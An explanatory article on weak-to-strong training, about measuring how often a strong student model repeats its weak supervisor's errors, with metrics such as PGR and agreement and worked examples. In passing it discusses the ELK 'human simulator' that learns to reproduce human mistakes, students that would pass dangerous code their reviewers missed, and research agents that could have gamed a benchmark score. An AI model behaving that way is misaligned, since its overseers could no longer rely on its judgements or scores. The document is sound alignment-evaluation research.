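# Measuring student accuracy on test items the weak supervisor labelled wrongly

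## Weak-to-strong training and why overall accuracy is not enough

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model (the strong student) learns a task from labels produced by a less capable model (the weak supervisor). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the procedure as a stand-in for the problem of training AI systems whose work people cannot check, which researchers cannot yet study directly. A small model takes the place of the human supervisor, and a large model takes the place of the AI system that is more capable than its human supervisors.

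"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" found that students consistently scored higher than the supervisors that had labelled their training data. This is a little surprising, because a student trains on its supervisor's many mistakes exactly as it trains on the correct labels. Overall test accuracy does not show how many of the supervisor's errors the student repeats, and a student can score higher than its supervisor while repeating most of them. To measure this, an evaluator has to score the student on only the test items that the supervisor labelled wrongly.

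### How the experiment runs

Weak-to-strong training starts with a dataset that has reference labels, which count as true when anyone scores a model. These labels usually come from whoever built the dataset, and some are wrong. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues took 22 public classification datasets, turned each into a two-way choice, and split the training data in half, keeping related items, such as several candidate answers to one question, in the same half. They then ran three rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that has already learned from a large general body of text.

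1. A small pretrained model trains on the first half with reference labels. This is the weak supervisor. It then predicts an answer for every item in the second half, and these predictions are the weak labels. A weak label can be hard, meaning a single class, or soft, meaning a probability for each class.
2. A large pretrained model trains on the second half with the weak labels. This is the strong student. It gets no reference labels.
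3. Another copy of the same large model trains on reference labels instead. This is the ceiling model, and its accuracy is an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when nothing is wrong with its teaching.

All three models then answer the same held-out test set, and the experimenter scores their answers against the reference labels. Burns and colleagues also saved the supervisor's predictions on the test set. This step is easy to leave out because the experimenter can calculate overall accuracy without saving each prediction, but the saved predictions are needed to identify later which test items the supervisor got wrong.

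Pretraining is the reason to hope that the second step works. A model that can write complicated code should already have some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked for. If so, training on the weak labels only has to draw out an ability the student already has, and flawed labels might be good enough for that.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual summary of such an experiment is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

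PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student 78.5% and the ceiling model 90%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, and the student scores 8.5 points above the supervisor, so PGR is 8.5/20, or 42.5%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling model has a PGR of 1. PGR can also fall outside that range. For example, it is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. When the ceiling is only a point or two above the supervisor, a handful of test items can change PGR by a large amount.

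PGR depends on each student's own ceiling, so comparing it across students can be misleading. In a small image-classification experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to supervise two stronger vision models. AlexNet scored 56.6%. The first student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%. The second reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. The second student is more accurate but has a lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher.

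In the main experiments, which used GPT-4-family models, PGR for the largest students was often above 50% on the language tasks. It was close to zero on chess puzzles when the supervisor was very small. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, PGR was usually around 10%.

PGR is still used as a main score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* to grade AI agents that searched for better training methods. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a chat-preference dataset and reached a PGR no higher than 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production-scale model, the gain was within the noise. On a separate set of maths problems, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem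 was often correct, so they could have scored well without any help from the supervisor. PGR goes up with anything that raises test accuracy and does not show how the accuracy was gained.

### Learning the task or learning the supervisor

A student trained on weak labels could learn the task and give the answers its own abilities support, or it could learn to predict the supervisor's answers and give those instead.

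The worry about the second outcome is older than weak-to-strong training. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system can predict what the vault's camera will show, and people want to train it to answer questions about what is actually happening in the room, even when a thief has tampered with the camera. They train it on questions whose answers they are sure of. The paper describes two "reporters" that this training could produce. The direct translator answers from the system's own understanding of the room. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that answer. If the people who wrote the training answers made no mistakes, the two reporters behave identically on every training question, so the training data does not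 favour either one. Their answers differ only later, when a thief does something clever enough to fool a human viewer.

If the human labellers made mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better than the honest reporter does, because it reproduces those mistakes. Weak-to-strong training has this problem from the start, because a weak supervisor always makes mistakes.

As a more ordinary example, suppose the supervisor sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and it takes sarcasm literally. A student that has learned to judge reviews will mark a sarcastic rave as negative, while one that has learned to predict the supervisor will mark it as positive. Both will give the same answer on sincere reviews that the supervisor labels correctly, so adding more of those reviews to the test can't distinguish the two students. In any task, the true answer and the supervisor's answer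 are the same wherever the supervisor is right. Only the supervisor-wrong subset, the test items on which the weak label differs from the reference label, can distinguish the two students.

Real students are mixtures, and they also make fresh errors that belong to neither description. This is why a single accuracy figure hides so much. Take the example from above with a test set of 1,000 items and a two-way choice. The supervisor is right on 700 and wrong on 300, and the student is right on 785. One student could reach 785 by getting all 700 of the supervisor's correct items right and putting right 85 of its 300 errors. Another could lose 70 of the 700 and put right 155 of the 300. Both have an accuracy of 78.5% and a PGR of 42.5%. But the first gives the supervisor's wrong answer on 215 items and the second does so on 145. Anyone worried about imitation would want to know which of the two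 they had trained. (Even then, some of those shared errors may be on items that are simply hard for both models.)

The supervisor's accuracy is no better as a guide. Burns and colleagues made several sets of artificial weak labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error, and the students' results varied widely. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically for a simple class of students. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, but a student trained by one group has twice the error of a student trained by the other.

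### What pushes a student towards imitation

Ordinary training on weak labels teaches the student to imitate the supervisor, because the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is lowest when the student's output matches the weak label, whether or not that label is correct. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited training data, a student that fits the weak labels should become a perfect copy of the supervisor, with a PGR of zero. In practice the data are limited and training is short, so the student stops well before that point, and what it has learned by then has to be measured.

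Their accuracy curves give some indirect evidence. On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, accuracy against the reference labels often rose at first, then began to fall before the student had finished one pass through the training data. Stopping training at the best moment, which the experimenters could identify only by using reference labels, raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks. They interpreted this as a sign that students learn something useful first and the supervisor's errors later. That interpretation is reasonable, but a falling accuracy curve does not show which items the student is starting to get wrong. Tracking accuracy on the supervisor-wrong subset during training would test it more directly.

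In a further experiment, Burns and colleagues made imitation effortless by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's verdict on the item and asked the student what it thought. The student could then fit the training labels by copying the verdict from the prompt. Under ordinary training, average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. The students were as capable as before, and the ceiling was still well above their performance, but copying the verdict was easier to learn than the task.

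### Supervisors who are people

This matters most where the supervisor is a person and the student is more capable than that person. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People would have to judge whether the code follows their instructions and is safe to run, and they would sometimes be wrong. A model that had learned the task from their judgements could flag a dangerous program that the reviewers had passed, but a model that had learned to predict the reviewers would pass it too, and checks that relied on the same reviewers would not reveal the mistake.

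Imitation may also be easier when the supervisors are human than in present experiments, where they are small models. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and are likely to become very good at predicting what people will think. They get no comparable training in predicting a small language model's errors. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their setup and the problem it is meant to model, and they warn that it may make their results look too good. A low rate of imitation with a small model as supervisor is therefore weak evidence that the rate would be low with human supervisors.

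To find the items the supervisor labelled wrongly, an evaluator needs correct reference labels, which nobody has for tasks beyond human judgement. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and use reference labels for scientific purposes, on tasks where they exist. They also note that they checked students against these labels many times while developing their methods, which risks tuning the methods to the answers. To limit that risk, they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks throughout the project.

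Disagreement between student and supervisor can be measured without reference labels, but it does not show which of the two is right. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students, which differ only in the true answers. Training on the first supervisor's labels gives a student that is worse than the supervisor in one situation and better in the other. A method that never sees a true answer cannot tell the situations apart, so in at least one of them it will get the direction of the change wrong at least half the time. Their proof covers students that are linear in their training labels and a squared-error score, so the exact figures do not carry over to fine-tuned language models. The underlying problem still applies to those models, because a weak label is a true answer plus an error, and the label alone does not show how much each contributes.

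Li and Cai also find that a limited number of correct labels can be enough to choose between supervisors, with the number depending on how much uncertainty the other information leaves. Evaluators therefore need tasks with trustworthy answers and a supervisor weak enough to get a useful number of those tasks wrong.

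## Choosing the test items and the labels that define the subset

An evaluator makes several decisions before comparing the supervisor's test answers with the reference labels, and each one affects which items end up in the supervisor-wrong subset. A poor choice can make a student look much more or much less imitative than it is.

### Separate items for training, labelling and testing

The supervisor's training items, the student's training items and the test items must not overlap. In their chess experiment, Burns and colleagues used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 to train the student and 5,000 for testing.

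If the supervisor labelled the items it had trained on, it would get most of them right because it had already seen their reference labels. The student would then learn from much more accurate labels than the experimenter intended, and the supervisor's accuracy on the test set would not reflect the accuracy of those labels.

The test items also have to be new to the student, even though comparing the weak labels on its training items with the reference labels would give a ready list of supervisor errors. The student has trained on those weak labels, and in the chess experiment it went through every puzzle five times. If it repeats the supervisor's wrong move on a training puzzle, it may simply have memorised the label. On a new puzzle, the student has not seen a label, so a repeated error must have some other cause, such as a habit learned from the supervisor or a puzzle that is hard for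 both models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that students reverted to their initial tendencies more often on unseen items than on training items. Scoring a student on its training items would therefore tend to overstate imitation.

Most experiments also need a validation set to decide when to stop training. When the research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student, it stopped training according to how well the student predicted weak labels on the validation set. Burns and colleagues did much the same on their text tasks. Doing this on the test set would select the version of the student that agrees most with the supervisor on the items under study. Stopping according to the test set's reference labels would bias the result in the other direction.

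The ceiling model should train on the same items as the student, so that only the labels differ. The code that Burns and colleagues released contains two training scripts. The original script trains the ceiling model on the student's half of the data, while the newer one saves computation by reusing a model trained on the supervisor's half. Training on different items probably has little effect on overall accuracy, but it adds another source of disagreement between the student and the ceiling model in an item-by-item comparison.

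Running the supervisor on the test set before training any student is worthwhile, because some datasets are too easy. On four of EleutherAI's 25 datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling model all had near-perfect scores. These datasets are little use for studying copied errors, because the supervisor makes hardly any errors to copy.

### Items that share a question or passage

Many of the text datasets began as multiple-choice questions. Burns and colleagues turned each question into several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer to be judged correct or incorrect. The label on one item can reveal the label on another. Suppose the question is which gas plants absorb during photosynthesis, and the supervisor has trained on an item that marks "carbon dioxide" as correct. It can then mark "nitrogen" as incorrect by elimination. This is a good reason to keep all the items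 from one question together when dividing the data, as Burns and colleagues did.

A question that appears in both the student's training data and the test set causes a different problem. Suppose the supervisor wrongly marked "nitrogen" as correct in the training data and wrongly rejects "carbon dioxide" in the test set. The student may also reject "carbon dioxide" because it memorized nitrogen as the answer. The evaluator would then record a repeated error on a new item, although the student had only memorized a training label.

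The same can happen when several questions refer to one passage, so the passage and all its questions should stay in one set. In preference data, replies to the same dialogue can appear in different comparisons, so it makes sense to keep all comparisons from a dialogue in one set. Burns and colleagues do not mention grouping their preference data this way.

The released code splits the training items at random, without grouping them. This does little harm for SciQ, a collection of science exam questions, because the code uses only one candidate answer per question. A version of the code that used all the candidates would need the grouping.

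### Turning probabilities into answers

On a two-way task, the supervisor usually produces a soft label, such as a 70% probability that a review is positive. To decide whether the supervisor was right, the evaluator has to turn that probability into a single answer. The usual rule, which the released code uses, is to take the more probable class, which means a threshold of 50%.

The rule ignores how confident the supervisor was. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models that assign probabilities of 49% and 51% to the same class. Their predictions are almost identical, but they get different hard labels. Two models that assign 99% and 51% get the same hard label, even though the first is far more confident.

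Items near the threshold can dominate the supervisor-wrong subset. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, so answers given with 55% confidence were right about 55% of the time. On a test set of 1,000 items, a calibrated supervisor might have an average confidence of 55% on 600 items and 92.5% on the other 400. It would get about 270 of the uncertain items and 30 of the confident ones wrong. Its overall accuracy would be about 70%, and about 90% of its errors would be on items where it only slightly favoured one answer. A soft label close to 50% barely trains a student towards either answer, so it means little if the student's answer on such an item matches the supervisor's.

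Dropping every uncertain item would leave only 30 errors in this example, which is too few for a reliable estimate. It is better to keep all the items in the main result and also report the student's accuracy separately for different levels of supervisor confidence. The supervisor's confident errors are more informative about imitation, because its training signal on those items was both strong and wrong. The evaluator should choose the confidence bands before seeing the student's answers, to avoid picking the bands that give the most striking result.

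A 50% threshold can also work badly for a supervisor that leans towards one class. For example, a supervisor might give positive reviews a 70% to 95% probability of being positive, and negative reviews a 40% to 65% probability. It separates the two groups perfectly, but a 50% threshold would count many of the negative reviews as errors. EleutherAI avoided this problem in its overall scores by using ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. The supervisor in this example would get a perfect ROC AUC. However, ROC AUC can't define the subset, because a ranking doesn't determine whether any single item is right or wrong.

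Another option is to set the threshold at the supervisor's median prediction, so that half of the items get each answer. Both teams applied a similar threshold to the student's predictions during training, as part of the confidence loss, which rewards the student for keeping to its own answers. Burns and colleagues set the threshold to split each batch in half. They justified this by saying that their classes were balanced, and noted that on unbalanced tasks the split should be based on the weak model's predictions. EleutherAI used the median of the latest 32 predictions.

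A 50% threshold is the better default for defining the subset because it matches what the student was taught. If the supervisor gives negative reviews a 60% probability of being positive, training on those labels pushes the student towards calling such reviews positive. A median threshold might count the supervisor as right on them and hide the error the student was learning. The median is still useful as a check, especially if the result changes a lot when the threshold moves.

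### One supervisor or a majority of several

Retraining the same small model with a different random seed gives a supervisor with somewhat different errors. An evaluator with several such supervisors could define the subset as the items that one of them labels wrongly, or as the items that most of them label wrongly.

If the student trained on one supervisor's labels, that supervisor's errors should define the subset. If a majority vote of several supervisors defines it instead, a student that only copies its own supervisor can look independent. Suppose supervisor A labelled the student's training data and gets 300 test items wrong. Supervisors B and C are both right on 90 of these, so a majority vote removes them from the subset. B and C are both wrong on 60 items that A gets right, so the vote adds those, and the subset now has 270 items. A student that always gives A's answer would score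 60 out of 270, or 22%. On the 300 items that A gets wrong, it would score zero, as it should.

A majority vote makes sense when the student trained on the combined labels. *Bayesian Weak S-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* describes a method that combines the judgements of several weak supervisors. With such a method, the labels that define the subset should come from the same combination, applied to the test items. A majority vote can also show whether students share the errors that are typical of small models in general. That result should have its own name, since it does not measure how closely a student follows the supervisor that taught it.

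Anyone comparing several runs should also check that they use the same test items. In the released code, one seed controls both training and data preparation. With SciQ, changing the seed changes which candidate answer appears beside each test question, so two supervisors with different seeds often label different items. To compare them, the evaluator should prepare the test set once and vary only the training seed.

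### Class balance inside the subset

The supervisor-wrong subset may be unbalanced even when the test set is balanced. For example, if the test set has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews and the supervisor calls too many reviews positive, most of the reviews in the subset will be negative.

| True class | Test items | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 500 | 450 | 50 |
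| Negative | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |

The supervisor is 70% accurate, and 250 of its 300 errors are on negative reviews. A student that answers "negative" every time would be right on 83% of the supervisor-wrong subset, but on only 50% of the whole test set and 36% of the items the supervisor labelled correctly. Someone who looked only at the supervisor-wrong subset might conclude that this student had learned to avoid its supervisor's mistakes.

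The simplest remedy is to calculate the student's accuracy separately for each true class in the subset and average the two. The student that always answers "negative" gets 100% on the negative reviews and 0% on the positive ones, for an average of 50%. The evaluator could instead discard negative reviews at random until the classes are equal, but that would leave only 100 of the 300 items. Averaging keeps all 300, although the accuracy on positive reviews will be less certain because it is based on only 50 items.

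A less extreme bias also matters, because a student that has learned very little about individual reviews will gain on this subset if it is even slightly more likely than its supervisor to answer "negative". The confidence loss can encourage this shift, because the version Burns and colleagues used assumes that half of the items belong in each class. They report that this balancing step made little difference in most cases but significantly improved results in a few. Where it helps, per-class accuracy can show whether the student has improved on both kinds of error or only moved its answers towards an even split.

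The median threshold can also balance the two kinds of error. If half of the test reviews are truly positive and the supervisor labels exactly half of them positive, then each negative review it labels positive is matched by a positive review it labels negative. This makes the subset easier to interpret, but the labels that define it differ from the ones that trained the student.

### What counts as wrong in each task

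Burns and colleagues prepared three types of data, and a supervisor error means something different in each.

For the text tasks, they tried to balance the two classes in every dataset. When they split up multiple-choice questions, they kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect candidate answers for each question. If one class still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly removed items from it until the classes were equal. The test sets were balanced as well, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. (The released code does not include this last rebalancing step, and its documentation warns that the settings differ from the paper's.)

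A supervisor error on a converted multiple-choice item is a wrong judgement about one candidate answer, and the supervisor might still have answered the original question correctly. For example, a supervisor might give the correct candidate a 90% probability of being right and an incorrect candidate 60%. It would pick the correct answer to the original question, but the item with the incorrect candidate still goes into the supervisor-wrong subset. Merging classes can hide errors. In one dataset, a model must decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Burns and colleagues combined "contradicts" and "neither", so a supervisor that confuses those two still counts as right.

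In the chess task, the model reads the moves leading up to a position and predicts the next one, rather than choosing between two fixed classes. The evaluator compares this prediction with the first move of the puzzle's solution. The weak label is the move to which the supervisor assigns the highest probability. If it differs from the solution's first move, the puzzle belongs in the supervisor-wrong subset.

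A chess puzzle usually allows many wrong moves, so the student and supervisor can both be wrong but give different answers. This cannot happen on a two-way task, which has only one wrong answer. An evaluator using chess puzzles therefore needs to save the moves themselves as well as whether they were correct. Even when both models choose the same wrong move, the student may not have learned it from the weak labels. Both models saw chess games during pretraining, including people's imperfect moves, and may have learned the same bad move there.

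In reward modelling, the reference label records which of two replies to a dialogue a human annotator preferred. The model scores each reply, and the difference between the scores determines the probability that the second reply is better. The supervisor counts as wrong when it gives the higher score to the reply the annotator rejected.

Here "wrong" means only that the supervisor disagreed with one annotator's choice. If the replies are about equally good, another annotator might have chosen differently, which would have put the item in the supervisor-right subset. Some items will therefore be in the supervisor-wrong subset because of an annotator's unusual preference or mistake.

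In this task, the model scores each reply separately, so swapping the order of the replies reverses its prediction, and it cannot favour whichever reply comes second. But it may favour some other feature, such as length. A supervisor that prefers long replies will be wrong mostly on pairs where the annotator chose the shorter one, so a student that always picks the shorter reply would score well on the subset. Evaluators should check the subset for obvious patterns like this one, even when the two classes are balanced.

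In the paper's reward-modelling task, the model scores both replies in a pair. The released code instead gives the model a single conversation from Anthropic's public preference data, and the model predicts whether it was the chosen or the rejected one. A good reply may have been rejected because the other was even better, which the model cannot determine from one reply alone. Supervisor errors in this version are therefore not comparable with errors in the paper's task.

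### What to publish

Goel and colleagues ask researchers to release models' predictions on individual items alongside their benchmark scores. Their comparison of 130 models relied on such predictions from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In weak-to-strong experiments, these predictions often already exist. The released code saves each test item's text, reference label, predicted answer and probabilities, but its short summary file contains only the overall accuracy.

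These records need matching by the item's text or a permanent identifier, because row numbers may not line up. The released code removes items that are too long for a model, as measured by that model's tokenizer, so a long item can be missing from the supervisor's results but present in the student's.

An evaluation of supervisor-wrong items should publish:

- The answers and probabilities of the supervisor, student and ceiling model on every test item, with the reference label and an identifier. Where there are more than two possible answers, this means the answer itself, as well as whether it was right.
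- The items in each data split, and the question, passage or dialogue that each item came from.
- The form of the weak labels used in training (soft or hard), the threshold that defines a supervisor error, and the results under any other threshold the evaluator tried.
- Which supervisor labelled the training data and which one defined the subset, with separate seeds for data preparation and training.
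- The size of the subset and the student's accuracy on it, both overall and for each true class.
- The rule for stopping training, including which items and labels it used.
- Where the reference labels came from and, if several people judged an item, each person's answer.

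## Computing student accuracy and agreement on each subset

Once the evaluator has matched the saved answers item by item, each test item belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the supervisor was right and whether the student was. The table gives each group's size as a share of the whole test set. The supervisor's accuracy is w, the student's accuracy on the supervisor-right subset is a_R, and its accuracy on the supervisor-wrong subset is a_W.

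| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right | Both right: w·a_R | Corrections: (1 − w)·a_W |
| Student wrong | New errors: w·(1 − a_R) | Shared errors: (1 − w)·(1 − a_W) |
| Total | w | 1 − w |

A shared error is any item that both models get wrong, whether or not the student copied the mistake.

For example, suppose a supervisor labels 700 of 1,000 two-choice items correctly, and two students train on its labels.

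| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 665 | 595 |
| New errors | 35 | 105 |
| Corrections | 120 | 190 |
| Shared errors | 180 | 110 |
| a_R | 95% | 85% |
| a_W | 40% | 63.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Agreement with supervisor | 84.5% | 70.5% |

### Overall accuracy

The student's overall accuracy, a, is the sum of the two groups in which it is right:

a = w·a_R + (1 − w)·a_W

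Student A's overall accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40%, or 78.5%. The better the supervisor, the less a_W affects the total. With a 90% accurate supervisor, going from correcting none of the supervisor's errors to correcting half of them would raise a student's overall accuracy by only 5 percentage points.

In this example, a student with 78.5% accuracy could have an a_W anywhere from 28.3% to 100%.

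Subtracting w from both sides of the formula gives the student's lead over its supervisor:

a − w = (1 − w)·a_W − w·(1 − a_R)

The first term is the corrections and the second is the new errors, so the student is more accurate than its supervisor exactly when its corrections outnumber its new errors. Student A has 120 corrections and 35 new errors, and student B has 190 and 105, so each gets 85 more items right than the supervisor. This difference is also the numerator of PGR.

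The same subtraction is useful for comparing a language model with a compressed copy that calculates at lower numerical precision. *HiFA4* (2026) calls the two terms "Helps" and "Hurts", and points out that accuracy stays the same if they are equal, however many answers have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that they roughly cancel in practice. Compression changes a smaller share of the correct answers than of the incorrect ones, because models tend to choose correct answers by a wider margin. On a four-choice question, a changed incorrect answer has at least about a one-in-three chance of becoming correct.

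PGR can hide a weak-to-strong student's changes in the same way. A perfect copy of the supervisor and a student that corrects 90 of the supervisor's errors but makes 90 new ones both have a PGR of zero.

### Agreement in a two-class task

Because a two-class task has only one wrong answer per item, agreement is the sum of the both-right and shared-error groups:

agreement = w·a_R + (1 − w)·(1 − a_W)

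Accuracy and agreement both include the items that both models get right. They differ only in the supervisor-wrong items they count: accuracy includes the corrections, and agreement includes the shared errors. So

a − agreement = (1 − w)·(2·a_W − 1)

and agreement is lower than accuracy exactly when a_W is above 50%. Burns and colleagues describe a student with agreement below its accuracy as fitting the true answers better than the weak labels that it trained on. Student B meets this condition and student A does not.

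*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) contains an equivalent formula, in which a model's accuracy minus its agreement with another model equals the other model's error rate minus twice the rate of errors they share. The paper is about when a model's agreement with other models is a good estimate of its accuracy. In a four-item example, two models each make two errors, one of which they share. Agreement and accuracy are both 50%, so the estimate is exact, but only because the first model is right on half of the items the second gets wrong.

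Agreement can also be compared with the supervisor's accuracy:

agreement − w = (1 − w)·(1 − a_W) − w·(1 − a_R)

Agreement minus supervisor accuracy, w, equals the shared errors minus the new errors. Burns and colleagues take agreement above w as a sign that the student is imitating some of the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor is right more than half the time, a student whose errors were scattered at random would make more new errors than shared ones, because the supervisor labelled more items correctly than wrongly. Agreement above w therefore shows that the student's errors cluster on the items the supervisor got wrong, but either imitation or items that are hard for both models could cause this.

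A student whose agreement is below w can still repeat the supervisor's errors. Student B's agreement is 70.5%, just above w. If it made 150 new errors instead of 105, its agreement would fall to 66%, but it would still give the supervisor's wrong answer on the same 110 items.

### Why both subsets matter

A student can raise a_W by contradicting its supervisor indiscriminately. Suppose we reverse a random 40% of student A's answers that match the supervisor's. This corrects 72 more of the supervisor's errors and raises a_W to 64%, slightly above student B's. It also makes 266 correct answers wrong, so a_R falls from 95% to 57% and overall accuracy falls to 59.1%. A student that always gave the opposite of the supervisor's answer would have an a_W of 100% and an a_R of zero.

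A student's accuracy on the items where it disagrees with the supervisor shows how selectively it disagrees on the supervisor's errors. In a two-class task, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. Student A disagrees with the supervisor on 155 items and is right on 77% of them, while Student B disagrees on 295 and is right on 64%. A student that disagreed at random would be right about 30% of the time, because the supervisor is wrong on about 30% of items.

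Both students are much more selective than that, but B's 140 additional disagreements don't make it more accurate than A, because they produce 70 more corrections and 70 more new errors. Someone mainly concerned about the student repeating its supervisor's mistakes might still prefer B. However, B makes three times as many errors as A on items that the supervisor labelled correctly, and a_W does not count those errors.

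### Working backwards from published totals

A paper might report supervisor accuracy, student accuracy and agreement without splitting the test set. For a two-class task, a reader can recover the missing figures:

a_W = 1/2 + (a − agreement) / (2·(1 − w))

a_R = (a + agreement − (1 − w)) / (2·w)

All three totals have to come from the same run and the same items. The formulas generally don't hold for medians across several datasets, which Burns and colleagues use in many of their graphs, or for ROC AUC scores such as EleutherAI's. Rounding matters more when the supervisor is more accurate. If w is 90%, a rounding error in the difference between accuracy and agreement becomes five times as large in a_W.

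Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, provide figures for a simple real case. Their supervisor is a rule that marks a film review as positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse is true. The student is a simple classifier that uses a pretrained model's representation of the text. They report error rates separately for each true class:

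| True class | Rule's error rate | Student's disagreement with rule | Student's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 35% |

Adding the first two columns counts each correction twice, because a correction is both an error by the rule and a disagreement. It counts shared errors and new errors, which together are the student's errors, once each. Subtracting the student's error rate and halving the result therefore gives the rate of corrections. For negative reviews, this is (11 + 12 − 4)/2, or 9.5 points out of the rule's 11, so a_W is about 86%. For positive reviews, it is 13.5 points out of 33, so a_W is about 41%. These are rough estimates, because Lang and colleagues report the worst of five training runs for each student figure, and the worst disagreement and worst error rate may come from different runs.

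The student corrected most of the rule's errors on negative reviews and did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. It may have learned to answer "negative" more readily. The formulas above use a_W, the plain share of all supervisor-wrong items that the student gets right, so the average of the two class figures cannot replace it.

### Baselines for student accuracy

In a two-class task, a student that guesses at random will average 50% on both subsets. Student A's a_W of 40% is worse than guessing, so something is drawing it towards the wrong answer on those items, whether the weak labels or some misleading feature of the items themselves.

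A second baseline is a student whose errors are independent of the supervisor's. Goel and colleagues define an independent model as one that is right on a random set of items whose size is determined by the model's accuracy. Such a student has the same accuracy on both subsets. If student B's errors were independent of the supervisor's, its a_W would be 78.5% instead of 63.3%, and its agreement would be 61.4% instead of 70.5%.

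Real students will usually fall short of this baseline even if they copy nothing, since items that are hard for one model are often hard for another. Error consistency corrects the overlap in errors for chance, so evaluators can compare students with different accuracies.

### What to divide the shared errors by

*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) addresses a similar problem in software updates, where people have become used to an old model's mistakes. It uses two ratios. The first is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, which is calculated the same way as a_R. The second is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. The second is necessary because a very accurate new model can score well on the first even if most of its few errors are new.

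For an update, a high share of old errors is reassuring, because users have seen those errors before. For a weak-to-strong student, it is a possible sign of imitation. The figure also depends heavily on the denominator, as the two students show:

| Shared errors as a share of | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| All test items | 18% | 11% |
| Supervisor's errors (1 − a_W) | 60% | 36.7% |
| Student's errors | 83.7% | 51.2% |
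| Items that either model got wrong | 53.7% | 27.2% |

*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) reports percentages of the student's errors. The student, a small language model called XLM-RoBERTa, was trained on a large model's labels to find and classify names in text. The large model had also made an error at the same place in 78.9% of cases where the student missed a name, and in 55.1% of cases where the student found a name but gave it the wrong type. These percentages do not show how many of the large model's errors the student corrected, so they are not enough to calculate a_W.

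A student can also lower this ratio without correcting any of the supervisor's errors. If student A still shared 180 errors with the supervisor but made 180 new errors instead of 35, the shared errors would fall from 83.7% to 50% of its total. Dividing by the number of supervisor errors avoids this problem, because that number is the same for every student of the same supervisor.

### Tasks with more than two possible answers

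In tasks such as chess, where an item has many wrong answers, the evaluator should divide the supervisor-wrong items into three outcomes:

- The student gives the correct answer. This share is still a_W.
- The student gives the supervisor's wrong answer. Call this share s_W.
- The student gives a different wrong answer. This share is 1 − a_W − s_W.

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) uses the same split for an image classifier trained on a ten-category dataset with 40% of the labels flipped at random. It counts the wrongly labelled images that the classifier gets right, those it gives the same wrong label, and those it puts in a third category. Unlike a weak-to-strong test, this experiment scores the classifier on its training images, so repeating the wrong label means memorising it.

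The formula for overall accuracy does not change, but agreement becomes w·a_R + (1 − w)·s_W. The gap between accuracy and agreement is now

a − agreement = (1 − w)·(a_W − s_W)

so a_W no longer has to exceed 50% for agreement to fall below accuracy. It only has to exceed s_W. A student that corrects 40% of the supervisor's errors and repeats 25% of them meets this condition. The published totals also reveal less, since a reader can work out the difference between a_W and s_W but not either figure separately.

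Suppose two students take a four-choice test on which the supervisor makes 300 errors, and each student corrects 120 of them. On the remaining 180, the first student gives the supervisor's wrong answer 120 times and a different wrong answer 60 times. The second gives the supervisor's wrong answer 40 times and a different wrong answer 140 times. Both have an a_W of 40%, but the first repeats the supervisor's answer on 67% of the errors it fails to correct, and the second on only 22%.

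If both models chose among the three wrong answers at random, they would match a third of the time. For questions with k choices, this random baseline is 1/(k − 1), which is usually too low. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared ordinary pairs of models, not supervisors and their students, from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with four-choice questions, pairs that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. On the other, where most questions had ten choices, the average was 42.3%, against 12.7% for random choices. The first student's 67% is twice the random baseline but not far above the 60% for ordinary pairs.

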